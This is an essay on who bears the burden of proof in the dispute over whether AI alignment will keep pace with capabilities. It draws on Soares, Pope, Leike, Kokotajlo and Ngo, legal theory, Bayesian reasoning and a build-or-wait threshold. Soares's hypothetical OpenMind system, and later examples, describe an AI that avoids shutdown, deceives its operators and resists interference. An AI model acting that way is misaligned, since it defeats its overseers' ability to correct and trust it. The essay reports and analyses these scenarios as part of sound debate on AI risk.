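# Who must prove what in the dispute over whether AI alignment will keep pace with capabilities

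## What is claimed about capabilities and alignment?

AI alignment means that an artificial intelligence system pursues what its developers or users intend. The term also covers the methods researchers use to achieve this. Capabilities are what a system is able to do, whatever it is trying to do. A model that could write a working computer virus has that capability even if it refuses every request for one; the refusal is part of its alignment.

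Developers produce both capabilities and alignment by training. A training program gradually adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model so that its outputs score better on some measure, such as how well it predicts the next word of a text, whether its code runs, or whether human raters like its answers. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, and no training covers every situation the model will meet. Developers therefore depend on the model to generalize, which means to keep working in situations unlike those in its training. For example, a model has generalized a capability if it learned addition from three-digit numbers and can then add ten-digit ones. It has generalized its alignment if it learned to defer to its users in short conversations and still defers when it runs a company's computers unattended for a week.

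Researchers disagree about whether alignment will generalize along with capabilities as AI systems grow more capable. Some predict that capabilities will at some point generalize much further than alignment, and that alignment will fail. Others expect alignment to keep up, and many say nobody knows.

### Soares's prediction

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares put the pessimistic view in the form people still debate. Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects that some team will eventually get a system whose abilities extend far beyond its training. He predicts that it will master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone, and that at the same moment its alignment will prove shallow and fail to extend with its abilities. He calls this point the "sharp left turn".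 The failure claim, as the term is used here, is that alignment which works on weaker systems will break once capabilities generalize far enough.

His example is an imaginary team called OpenMind, which trains its systems in video games and simulated worlds and succeeds in getting them to pursue an objective that the operators describe in English. To make the systems accept shutdown, OpenMind trains them to let characters who represent the operators remove them from the game. To keep them from doing sweeping damage, it trains them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also trains them on moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent in a given situation, and they learn the correct answers as readily as they learn anything else. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy and that MIRI had worried needlessly.

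In Soares's account, one of the systems then takes the turn. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training, which made its thinking more accurate, lasts. OpenMind had also trained it to accept shutdown, but that only made it behave as the team wished. After the turn, the system starts to avoid shutdown and deceives its operators where deception is useful.

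Soares's reason is that many different kinds of training teach the same useful ways of thinking, much as all sorts of problems about bags of apples rest on the same arithmetic. He compares good capabilities to an "attractor well", a basin into which a ball rolls from a wide range of starting points. But he argues that this doesn't settle what the system uses its thinking for, and that nothing of comparable strength draws its goals toward those of the people who trained it. He also argues that growing capabilities can undermine alignment training. A system with almost any goal will get further if nobody switches it off, so better reasoning gives it more grounds for getting round its shutdown training. Soares illustrates this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, yet when their human descendants came to understand this, they did not adopt spreading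 their genes as a goal, and even invented condoms.

Soares qualifies this prediction in several ways. The turn does not require a system that rewrites its own code, he says, although that would be one way to reach it; humans outstripped the other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains. He says that alignment will fail "by default", which leaves room for somebody to find a technical remedy. He considers the problem a normal one, of the kind that scientists have mastered in other fields, and attributes his pessimism to how few people are working on its hardest parts.

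Later statements from MIRI combine the prediction with a demand on governments. In *The Problem*, which Soares co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. They expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like today's understanding and methods, and they say governments should respond quickly. Soares was still making the case in September 2026, when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the first anniversary of the book of that name and appealed for more people to help.

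### Those who expect alignment to last, and those who say nobody knows

The opposite prediction, the persistence claim, is that alignment methods, with ordinary improvement, will keep working as capabilities grow. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution, and expects alignment techniques mostly to carry over even if AI capabilities jump. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, summarizes a common reason for such confidence, which is that people generally find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one, and could pass that preference on to an AI that does know how. Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, thinks that the present tools will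 probably suffice, because each aligned model can help to supervise the next. Jan Leike (2026), who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, is more guarded in *Alignment is not solved*. He reports that simple corrections have worked very well on recent models, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to align systems whose actions people can no longer follow. He plans to get there in small steps, by building a model that his team can trust and that is as good at alignment research as they are, then letting it work on the harder problem.

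People who take the agnostic position think that present evidence establishes neither claim. The systems examined so far are mostly ones whose work people can still check, but the prediction that matters is about systems whose work they can't. Kraus (2025) reviews the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky in this spirit in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, reproduces a graph by his colleague Chris Olah that expresses the position as a curve, spreading opinion about the difficulty of alignment over a range of levels. (Hubinger himself is not neutral. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned and remains very worried about later ones.) Agnostics need not put the chances at fifty-fifty or be indifferent to what companies do next, and someone on either side could dispute their claim about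 how much the evidence can show.

Soares and Leike agree that alignment is unsolved and that people could solve it, but they disagree about whether improving present methods step by step will lead to a solution. Byrnes describes a similar disagreement. He agrees with the optimists that a robust motivation to be obedient or helpful can guide a system through a wide variety of new situations. The pessimists doubt that the motivation is robust to begin with, or that it would stay robust as the system keeps discovering new ideas and options.

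### Four things that could need proving

So far these are predictions about what training will do. But people cite them when they decide which research to fund, whether to change jobs, and what to permit by law, and for those purposes a prediction may be more than they need, or less. At least four different claims could stand in need of proof:

- that alignment will fail once capabilities generalize far enough
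- that alignment will hold
- that a given probability, of failure or of catastrophe, is the right one
- that a company may build or release a given system

Much of the dispute comes from treating one of these claims as another. Perhaps the most common mistake is to infer from "nobody has shown that alignment will fail" that "alignment will hold". Pope's title could encourage this inference, though he does not rely on it. If he is right that evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn, it follows only that Soares has lost a central analogy. Pope knows that he needs something further to show that alignment will last, so he separately lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and says he expects no catastrophic interference between any pair. A reader could accept his account of evolution and reject his expectation about the techniques, or the reverse.

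Garriga-Alonso makes three of the four claims in one short essay. His title predicts without qualification that alignment will happen. In his opening lines he is fairly but not fully convinced of it, which is a claim about probability, though he gives no number. By the end he is saying what people should do: with the old worry reduced, they can turn to animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds and other problems, while researchers still take the obvious precautions. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article from early 2026, he acted on this and left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Even if he is right on all three claims, each needs separate support, since someone could agree that alignment will probably hold and still think the remaining chance of disaster justifies a career spent reducing it.

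Soares's own wording allows a slide as well. He introduces his picture of AI progress as a "guess", and a little later writes that alignment will "predictably" fail. A critic can hold him to the second word and demand something near proof; a defender can point to the first and answer that he only ever offered odds. (He does not mean small odds. He disclaims, in a footnote, any argument that rests on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.)

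Numerical estimates often make this dispute more confusing. Transformer reports three, each for a different event. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks that people could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, given international coordination and heavy spending on safety. Dalrymple's and Greenblatt's estimates also rest on nearly opposite assumptions about how hard people will try. None of the three is the probability that alignment fails to generalize, because alignment could fail in a system that people manage to contain, and people could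 cause a catastrophe by misusing a perfectly obedient system.

Even agreement on the risk would not settle whether anyone may build the system. Dalrymple's revision was good news for those who had feared a 50% chance of disaster, but Transformer points out that a 5% chance of extinction could still make AI the biggest threat humanity faces. Stuart Russell, an AI professor cited in the same article, believes that safe and aligned AI is possible, but says companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the level of risk that society accepts from nuclear reactors. Russell could therefore accept much of the persistence claim and still refuse permission to build the system.

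The standard for calling a system "safe" varies just as widely. Soares, following Yudkowsky, is content to call an advanced system safe if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He is describing success on a problem he thinks people are about to fail, and no regulator would approve a system on that basis. Still, one of the most pessimistic people in the field uses the word more loosely than Russell does, so the two could agree on a system's risks and disagree about whether it was "safe".

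Bensinger and colleagues argue that governments need to respond rapidly because they expect extinction. A critic who refutes that expectation removes their reason for the policy, but doesn't show that companies may go ahead, because a much smaller chance of extinction might be reason enough to stop them.

### An argument or a warning

The question of who must prove what dates back to Soares's post. Partway through, he recounts an exchange he has had with several people. They tell him that no single AI could take control of the future, because some larger body, such as a state, would already have a slightly weaker AI and would use it to stop the first. He answers that animal capabilities rose abruptly when natural selection produced humans, who with their machines far exceed every other species in speed through the air, altitude and cargo. They reply that natural selection did not work very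 intelligently, or that humans owe their lead to culture, which already exists and which a new AI could not invent again. Soares then stops arguing and remarks that disbelief in the hard problem is a surefire way to avoid tackling it. He goes on to introduce the sharp left turn, "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it".

A critic would say that Soares is refusing to carry the burden of proof. He has forecast the most serious event imaginable, declined to answer the last objection, and described doubt as a way of avoiding work. Anyone predicting a disaster could do the same. People who don't believe in a problem won't work on it, whether or not the problem is real.

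A sympathizer reads the post as a warning, since Soares says he hopes to point new researchers at a neglected difficulty, and someone warning that a bridge is down does not usually stop to explain the engineering. Soares was not very happy with the post and published it as better than nothing. He allows that readers might need a much deeper treatment of the counterarguments before they agreed. He does argue for his claim, with the reasoning about the attractor well that follows the lines that annoy his critics, but he declines to defend it against every objection before asking people to act on it.

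Commenters responded to both parts. One granted that clear thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals might share a deep structure, but asked why they should arrive together. This reader noted that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, yet the people who learned to harness enormous amounts of energy did not thereby learn to create enormous amounts of matter. Another asked whether anyone had spelled out the analogy with evolution. A third suggested that alignment had lagged behind capabilities in evolution simply because natural selection was not directed at it. One of Soares's defenders replied that if the critic meant alignment was otherwise just as easy as capabilities, this was itself "a claim that needs to be argued for positively". The following year, Pope put the burden on Soares instead, asking why, without the evolutionary analogy, anyone should even consider a prediction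 as specific as his.

Each side wanted the other to prove its case first. Meanwhile, companies keep training more capable systems, and someone has to decide what to do about each system before the dispute is settled. The dispute is over whether Soares must prove that alignment will fail before anyone needs to slow down, or the builders must prove that it will hold before they continue.

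## What does a burden of proof settle?

"Burden of proof" is a legal phrase. A court has to reach a verdict even when the evidence leaves it in doubt, so everyone involved needs to know in advance who loses in that case. A burden of proof is therefore a duty to support a claim and a rule for what happens if the support falls short. People arguing about alignment often invoke the duty without saying what happens if nobody can meet it.

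### The parts of a legal burden

In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) describes a customer who sues a dry cleaner for losing her dress. She has lost her receipt, and the cleaner's books contain no record of the dress. She starts with the burden of production, so she must offer some evidence or a judge can dispose of the case without putting it to a jury. She also carries the burden of persuasion, which means she loses if her evidence is too weak at the end. She does lose, although nobody has shown that she never brought the dress in.

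Walton and Macagno (2010) explain in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* that the burden of persuasion stays with the same party for the whole trial. A tactical burden, the practical need to say more when the other side has the stronger case, passes back and forth. Someone who claims that a good argument has "shifted the burden of proof" is often describing only the tactical burden.

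The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (Gordon and Walton, 2010) defines four standards. The lowest, a "scintilla of evidence", requires only one usable argument, so a claim and its denial can both meet it. A "preponderance of the evidence", the standard in most civil cases, requires one side's case to be only slightly stronger than the other's. "Clear and convincing evidence" requires a wide margin, and proof "beyond reasonable doubt" also requires that little weight remain on the other side. Both the failure claim and the persistence claim would easily meet the lowest standard, but neither comes near the highest.

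The burden of persuasion matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. O'Connor (1993), in *Director, Office of Workers Compensation Programs*, describes a "true doubt" rule under which the US Department of Labor decided such cases in favor of people claiming black lung benefits. A claimant with the same evidence would have lost if the burden had been on the claimant, and neither result would show whether coal dust had made that person ill.

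Traditionally, whoever asserts something must prove it, but Walton notes many exceptions. A defendant who pleads insanity may have to prove it, but in California the prosecution has to disprove self-defence. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a 2005 case about schooling for disabled children, the US Supreme Court said that the burden of proof usually falls on the party seeking relief.

Outside court the maxim is even less helpful. In *Presumptions, burdens of proof, and explanations*, Bodlović (2020) finds three ways to read it as putting the burden on only one side, which could be whoever speaks first, whoever challenges an accepted belief, or whoever makes a positive claim (since, supposedly, nobody can prove a negative). The first reading puts the burden on Soares, who published before Pope replied, though a company that trains a more capable system is already relying on the opposite assumption.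 The second depends on whose beliefs count as accepted. The third doesn't help, because "alignment will fail" and "alignment will hold" are both positive claims, and each denies the other.

Two other rules assign the burden of proof according to the parties' circumstances instead of their claims, and the rules conflict. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, point out that taxpayers have to prove their income because they keep the records. But a used-car buyer usually has to look for the car's faults, even though the seller knows the car far better, because the seller has a motive to keep quiet about them. An AI company resembles both the taxpayer and the seller. It holds the training records and the unreleased models, which is a reason to make it produce the evidence, but it also has a product to sell, which is a reason to have someone else look for problems.

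### Can a dispute about facts have a burden of proof?

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, doubt that the legal idea carries over to argument in general. Courts have to make practical decisions, so they need a threshold at which the evidence is enough. A discussion often aims only to raise or lower people's degree of belief, and then it may not matter whether their belief passes any particular level. If Soares's argument about attractor wells raises a reader's estimate of the chance of failure from 20% to 30%, the reader has learned something, whether or not 30% meets a standard of proof.

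Dare and Kingsbury reach a similar conclusion by looking at what courts are for. A court that presumes innocence acts as if the accused were innocent, without believing it, in order to protect people's rights. They cite the case of Chris Fowlie, a campaigner for marijuana law reform in New Zealand. Police searched him illegally and found marijuana in his pocket, but the judge excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge, which suggests that the court's main aim was not to find out what he was carrying.

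A default position can do damage when the aim is to find the truth. In the early 1980s, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting in 1983 that a bacterium was involved, but the Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's paper for its annual meeting, though it turned down only eight of 67 submissions. The US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think the profession put too heavy a burden on the new theory. They also report a defence of the doctors, which is that the old drugs were safe and healed most ulcers within weeks, while the first antibiotics had side effects. This was a good reason to change prescriptions slowly, but not to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers.

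*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) distinguishes an attitudinal burden, which is a requirement to have enough evidence for your view, from a dialectical burden, which is a requirement to present that evidence to others. Most of the confusion here comes from treating the two as the same, but someone can have one without the other. For example, most people have good grounds for believing that the Earth is round, and nobody expects them to present those grounds whenever the subject comes up.

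Aijaz and colleagues argue that the attitudinal burden is always even when people only want the truth. Whatever makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount, so one cannot need better evidence than the other. Someone who puts the chance that alignment fails at 30% is also putting the chance that it holds at 70%, and both numbers need support.

The attitudinal burden becomes uneven only when people have to act and one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other. Aijaz and colleagues discuss Dare and Kingsbury's example of a man cleaning gutters who must decide whether to climb a borrowed ladder. He needs good evidence that the ladder is safe before he climbs it, but he can stay on the ground without any evidence that it is unsafe. They contrast this with a driver who is late for an appointment and comes to an unexpected fork in the road. A wrong turn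 to the left would be as bad as a wrong turn to the right, so the driver needs no more evidence for one turn than for the other.

Dialectical burdens can be uneven even when truth is the only aim, because people have limited time. Someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct can leave the arguing to whoever denies it, while someone who says that the Crimean War was faked has to give a reason before anyone else needs to respond. To many people, a forecast that AI will wipe out humanity sounds more like the claim about the war, and they can fairly ask Soares to argue first. But Aijaz and colleagues add that someone who makes an outlandish claim may even out the burden just by explaining why the claim merits attention, without establishing it. Soares's account of why alignment would fail to keep pace with capabilities arguably does this. If so, his critics owe a reply, but the burden only determines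 who should argue next.

Walton gives burdens of proof a larger role. He defines a burden as an allocation, made within a reasoned dialogue, that sets how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other. The two sides take turns, keep track of what each has conceded, and follow agreed rules toward a goal. Ideally they set the main burden at the outset and keep it for the whole exchange. Smaller burdens arise and lapse with particular moves, such as asserting something or asking a loaded question. Walton's main reason for assigning burdens is that an argument over a controversial issue can otherwise go on forever, with one person asking "why?", the other answering "why not?", and neither ever having to concede.

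He also distinguishes disputes, in which the two sides defend opposite theses, from weaker disagreements, in which one side has a thesis and the other only casts doubt on it. People arguing about alignment move between the two without noticing. An agnostic who questions Soares's reasoning has no thesis about whether alignment will fail, but a critic who also claims that alignment will hold, as Pope does in a single essay, has entered a dispute and must prove that claim.

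In reply to Hahn and Oaksford, Walton and Macagno argue that everyday arguments are structured enough like trials for the burden of proof to apply to them too. They use an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in a property, B is against it, and M will invest only after learning that it would be profitable. If M stays in doubt, M keeps the money, and B wins without having to argue. A therefore carries the burden, which Wigmore calls the "risk of nonpersuasion".

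This shows that burdens exist outside court, but the example works because M has a decision to make, which is the condition Hahn and Oaksford started from. The example also shows why the alignment dispute has no obvious starting allocation of the burden. If M is a legislature and Soares asks it to ban a kind of training, the training stays legal when M is in doubt, and Soares bears the risk. If M is a licensing agency and a company asks it for permission, the system stays unbuilt when M is in doubt, and the company bears the risk. The evidence about alignment could be the same in both cases. Walton's scheme requires participants to agree at the outset on what each has to prove, and Soares and his critics never did.

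### When does an absence of proof count as evidence?

People argue from ignorance if they conclude that alignment will keep pace with capabilities because nobody has shown that it will fall behind, or that it will fall behind because nobody has shown that it will keep pace. Logic textbooks traditionally list this kind of argument as a fallacy. Walton describes it as a step from not accepting a claim to accepting its opposite, and thinks it is sometimes reasonable.

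Two of his examples are reasonable for different reasons. In one, the FBI investigates a man called Bob thoroughly and finds no sign that he is a spy, so a commission tentatively concludes that he isn't. Finding nothing is evidence here, because a thorough search would probably have turned up something if Bob were a spy. In the other, Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded, and handles it as if it were. He has no evidence either way, but presumes that it is loaded because the opposite mistake could kill someone. A regulator who treats an untested AI system as dangerous is reasoning like Larry, perhaps rightly, but should not later cite that caution as evidence that the system was dangerous.

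For cases like Bob's, Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, show that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones, and that others of the same form can be strong. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, set out the mathematics with the example of a drug that has produced no toxic effects in tests. How far this supports the conclusion that the drug is harmless depends on three things: the test's sensitivity (how often it catches a toxic drug), its selectivity (how often it clears a harmless one), and the prior, which is the probability that the drug was toxic before anyone tested it. Bayes' theorem combines them:

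P(harmless | clear test) = P(clear | harmless) × P(harmless) ÷ [P(clear | harmless) × P(harmless) + P(clear | toxic) × P(toxic)]

Suppose that the drug is as likely to be toxic as not, and that the test clears 95% of harmless drugs. If the test also catches 90% of toxic ones, a clear result raises the probability that the drug is harmless from 50% to about 90%. If it catches only 10% of them, a clear result raises that probability only to 51%. Now suppose that the test is still poor but only one such drug in ten is toxic. A clear result again leaves the probability of harmlessness at about 90%, but it was 90% before the test, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. Hahn and Oaksford use this reasoning to explain why it sounds silly to say that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. People think ghosts unlikely to begin with, and no available test would be good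 at detecting one.

An AI system's good behaviour so far is like a clear test result for a drug. How reassuring it is depends on how often today's systems would show signs of trouble if alignment were going to fail in much more capable ones. In Soares's story, OpenMind's systems give the right answers until they take the turn, so observing them beforehand would almost never reveal the problem. Someone who expects alignment to fail gradually, with many smaller failures on the way, could agree with Soares on every observation and still find the record reassuring, because they would expect signs of trouble to have appeared already.

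The reverse argument, that alignment will fail because nobody has shown it will hold, similarly depends on how likely it is that someone would have shown this by now if it were true. If researchers don't yet know how to show it, the demonstration would be missing either way, so its absence is only weak evidence that alignment will fail.

### A threshold for building

Someone eventually has to decide whether to build, and that decision requires a threshold. *In the space of reasonable doubt* (Vorms and Hahn, 2019) explains why the threshold depends on the decision as well as the evidence. A modest chance of rain may justify carrying a light umbrella but not hauling heavy plants up to a rooftop to be watered and back down at night. The probability of rain is the same in both cases, but the consequences of being wrong are different.

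The threshold for building an AI system follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that alignment fails, L the loss if it fails, and B the benefit if it holds, with not building as the zero point for both. Building yields B with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so it is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − p)B > pL

Adding pB to both sides gives B > p(B + L), and therefore

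p < B/(B + L)

If the loss would equal the benefit, the threshold is 50%. If the loss would be nine times the benefit, the threshold is 10%, because a 90% chance of gaining B balances a 10% chance of losing 9B. If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 1%. The table applies these thresholds to two people who disagree about alignment.

| Loss if alignment fails | Build only if p is below | Someone who puts p at 2% | Someone who puts p at 20% |
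|---|---|---|---|
| L = B | 50% | builds | builds |
| L = 9B | 10% | builds | does not build |
| L = 99B | 1% | does not build | does not build |

Their disagreement about alignment changes the decision only in the middle row, where the threshold falls between their estimates. In the bottom row, even the optimist shouldn't build, despite being 98% sure that alignment will hold.

A "burden on the builder" amounts to a low threshold. If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, a company that must prove its system safe needs good grounds for putting p below 1%. This is also one way to understand precautionary principles, which call for action against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. The threshold depends only on L and B, so a strict burden on the builder is no evidence that p is high, just as Larry's caution is no evidence that the gun is loaded. Vorms and Hahn describe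 a juror who rationally believes that the defendant is guilty but votes to acquit because the case falls short of the standard for conviction. A legislator could likewise vote against a system while expecting it to turn out fine.

The criminal standard fits this model only loosely. William Blackstone, the 18th-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, then by the same algebra a jury should convict when it is more than about 91% sure of guilt. But Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, notes that the International Criminal Court applies the same standard to war crimes as a local court does to petty theft, which is hard to explain if the threshold depends on the stakes. Anyone who demands proof "beyond reasonable doubt" about AI is applying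 a fixed standard that was not based on what AI could do.

Gordon and Walton object to reading standards of proof as probabilities, arguing that probability theory needs statistics that people in a factual argument rarely have. The objection is fair for p, since there are no past superintelligent systems whose failures we could count. But the formula needs only a judgment about whether p is above or below the threshold, and people who decide to build have made that judgment whether or not they state it. If they accept that the loss would be 99 times the benefit and go ahead, they are acting as if p were below 1%.

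A more serious weakness is that the formula compares only building now with never building. Vorms and Hahn point out that someone whose evidence falls short may be able to look for more before deciding. Waiting can be the better choice even when p is below the threshold. Suppose the loss would be nine times the benefit and p is 8%, so that the formula favours building. The expected gain is 0.92B − 0.72B, or 0.2B. Now suppose a year's delay would lose 0.1B but reveal for certain whether alignment will fail. A developer who waits, and then builds only if alignment will succeed, can expect 0.92B − 0.1B, or 0.82B, about four times as much. No real test is that good, and if nobody learned anything during the year, the delay would only lose 0.1B. So anyone arguing for delay has to explain what people would learn in the meantime.

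Competition also changes the calculation. Louis Kaplow, in an article also called *Burden of Proof*, warns that stricter standards in court can, in plausible settings, increase the number of false convictions. A strict burden on AI developers could also backfire if it stopped only the careful ones. Suppose that only one of two companies will build a system, that the second will certainly build a similar one if the first doesn't, and that everyone shares the benefit or loss either way. Not building then no longer has a value of zero, so the first company does better to build whenever its own probability of failure is lower than its rival's, however large L is. A company could accept a 20% chance of catastrophe on the grounds that its competitor would run a 30% chance, and the competitor, with a higher opinion of its own methods, could argue the same. For a government that could stop both companies,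 the original formula would apply again, and at L = 99B it should stop them.

Finally, people disagree about L and B at least as much as about p. Bensinger and colleagues expect failure to mean human extinction, while others picture an expensive accident from which people recover. Someone who counts the generations that would never be born will make L enormous, and someone with a disease that only a much better AI could cure may put B very high. The estimates also depend on whose gains and losses count, because a company may keep much of the benefit while the loss falls mostly on people who never agreed to the risk. Two people who agree that p is 5% could give opposite advice if one thinks the loss is 99 times as large as the benefit and the other thinks it is nine times as large.

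## Which prediction is more specific, that alignment holds or that it fails?

Anyone who wants to apply a threshold for building needs an estimate of p, the probability that alignment fails. Nobody has watched alignment succeed or fail in a superintelligent system, so people start from a prior. Each side argues that the other's prediction is more specific, which makes it less likely at the outset and leaves the other side with the burden of proof. Pessimists say that "alignment holds" is the narrow prediction, because almost anything an AI might come to want would be bad for people. Optimists say that "AI takes over" is the narrow one, because so much has to go wrong first.

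If one claim is more specific than another because it is a special case of it, it can't be more probable. "It will rain tomorrow afternoon" can't be likelier than "it will rain tomorrow", because rain in the afternoon is also rain tomorrow. Likewise, Soares's sharp left turn can't be more probable than alignment failure in general, which also includes slow failure. But this rule doesn't rank failure against persistence, because neither is a special case of the other. To call one of those two more specific, someone has to lay out the possibilities and decide what share of them each covers.

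### The map of an unseen planet

Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for the forecast AI 2027, defended the older case for AI risk in the comments on AI researcher Richard Ngo's essay *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*. That case, made by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was that a system could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and resist interference. Ngo replied that showing something is possible does not come close to showing it is the default outcome.

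Kokotajlo asked Ngo to imagine a game with a crude, many-sided die that everyone knows is loaded. A player first believes that one symbol brings disaster, then learns that every symbol except one does. Kokotajlo said the player should now expect disaster, even without believing that the sides are equally likely. Ngo objected that building something already picks out a small section of the possibilities. Kokotajlo replied that he had made the die loaded to allow for that.

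His reply works only if nobody knows which way the die is loaded. Suppose the die has 20 sides, each with a different symbol, and only one symbol is safe. A fair roll is safe 5% of the time, but if the maker loads the die so that the safe symbol is 100 times as likely as any other, the roll is safe 84% of the time. AI developers are trying to load the die toward safety. The two sides disagree about how well they can do it, and counting the symbols doesn't help settle that disagreement.

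Kokotajlo also compared the question to predicting the surface of the farthest Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way. Nobody knows what it looks like, but anyone can be confident that it doesn't match a particular map, because any one map describes only a tiny fraction of the possible surfaces. This is true even of a map of Earth, the one such planet whose surface we know well. He thought Yudkowsky and Bostrom had given similar reasons to think safe AI is a small fraction of the possible outcomes, so the burden of proof should fall on "whoever wants to claim that AI will be fine by default".

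Ngo replied that researchers understood goals nowhere near well enough to say that everything outside a very small region leads to disaster. He called the argument circular because it assumes that an AI's goals are unbounded by default, meaning that there is always more of something for the AI to get, and then concludes that bounded goals would be very hard to produce. The comparison is also weak because people need something more like a planet with breathable air than a match to one exact map. Many different maps would do, though nobody knows how many.

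Kokotajlo and Ngo had already argued about bounded goals, such as putting a strawberry on a plate and then doing nothing else. Kokotajlo said that people had tried hard to think of safe goals for a superintelligence, and that even modest ones like this failed once someone worked out the details. Ngo answered that he was a general intelligence himself and could put a strawberry on a plate without causing a catastrophe. Kokotajlo asked him to imagine waking up in a giant robot body on an alien planet, where slow-witted aliens order him to move a berry but leave their workshop so unguarded that he could kill them and rescue everyone back on Earth. Kokotajlo thought Ngo would not move the berry. The story suggests that Ngo can be trusted with the strawberry partly because he has little to gain from disobeying. But it assumes that the captive cares about the people on Earth, and the two disagreed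 about whether training would give an AI any such wider concern.

Ngo and Kokotajlo also proposed different reference classes, the sets of past cases used to set a prior. Ngo started from earlier technology, where "we build things that do what we want". Kokotajlo said that AI could just as well belong with invasive species, which displace the natives, or with the unintended side effects of new inventions. He called this exchange "reference class tennis" and thought it was reasonable for people who know very little. In another discussion, a commenter drew a rough prior from what happened to other species after humans surpassed them. Housecats did well, rats and raccoons did fine by accident, people nearly wiped out whales and gorillas before starting to protect them, and pigs and chickens arguably got something worse than extinction. Choosing this reference class therefore doesn't settle the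 prediction, which still depends on which of these animals we turn out to resemble.

Ngo and Kokotajlo ended closer together than they began. Ngo agreed that the old arguments should have made people more worried, but thought many had become too worried, such as Yudkowsky, who held that the default path has roughly no chance of success. Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance that people had overreacted. He still placed the burden of proof on the optimists, but was glad that the field was moving from debating who bears that burden to making more rigorous arguments.

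### Counting possible AIs

In 2025, Duncan Sabien, who co-wrote the 2026 anniversary piece with Yudkowsky and Soares, restated the case that the optimists bear the burden of proof. He pictured the data that developers choose as a teal shape and the AIs they might get as black shapes. Many black shapes fit the teal one equally well, but they differ wherever the teal one doesn't constrain them. He argued that since nobody can tell from testing which black shape they have, getting a safe one would be luck.

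Zack Davis, a blogger who shares Sabien's fear of superintelligence, objected that this leaves out inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A neural network can represent astronomically many functions that fit its training data. As Davis understands the research, training tends to find simple ones, because far more settings of the network's numbers produce a simple function than a complicated one. If so, the number of possible misaligned AIs is little evidence that training will produce one. Someone who expects misalignment has to explain why the simplest function that fits the data would be a misaligned one.

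Sabien agreed that the bias is real and a reason for slight optimism, but thought it too weak to remove the problem. He said the only sane prior is that developers don't know how to choose the right data, and compared the situation to computer security, where a defender has to close every way in. He therefore put the burden of proof on the claim "we know how to do this safely" and denied that anyone must show exhaustively that it isn't safe. He acknowledged that Christiano, whom he considers far more expert, finds the optimistic case more promising than he does, but he knew of nobody he respected who could explain concretely why things are definitely fine.

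A MIRI colleague sided with Sabien and asked why a preference for simple functions should lead to harmless ones, since many simple functions could fit the data if the data don't specify what developers want. Davis replied that people can get a good idea of what a model has learned by looking at its data, and that current language models seem fairly safe for the same reason that text from the internet is. He added that this would no longer be reassuring once AIs train other AIs on machine-written data too fast for people to check. The colleague pointed out that most companies plan to do this. Davis said he had never claimed that aligning a superintelligence was easy, only that the simple counting argument was wrong.

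Davis is right about the counting. Sabien can still make the weaker point that nobody can yet say which data would be enough. That is a good reason to reject a developer's assurance of safety, but it is not a prediction that the system will be unsafe. Predicting either that alignment will fail or that it will hold requires some account of what training tends to produce.

Counting the ways a network could turn out can give a badly wrong prediction in a case that people can check. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes a network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10 to the power of 430 million ways to assign an answer to every pair. The network trained on 992 problems. Almost all the assignments that get those 992 right get nearly everything else wrong. Counting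 would therefore predict that the network memorizes its examples and fails on new ones, but it learned to add.

Networks can fit their training data and still fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately looked for such networks and found many, some of them close to the good network that ordinary training had reached. The good network got 98.5% of new examples right, while the bad ones did little better than chance.

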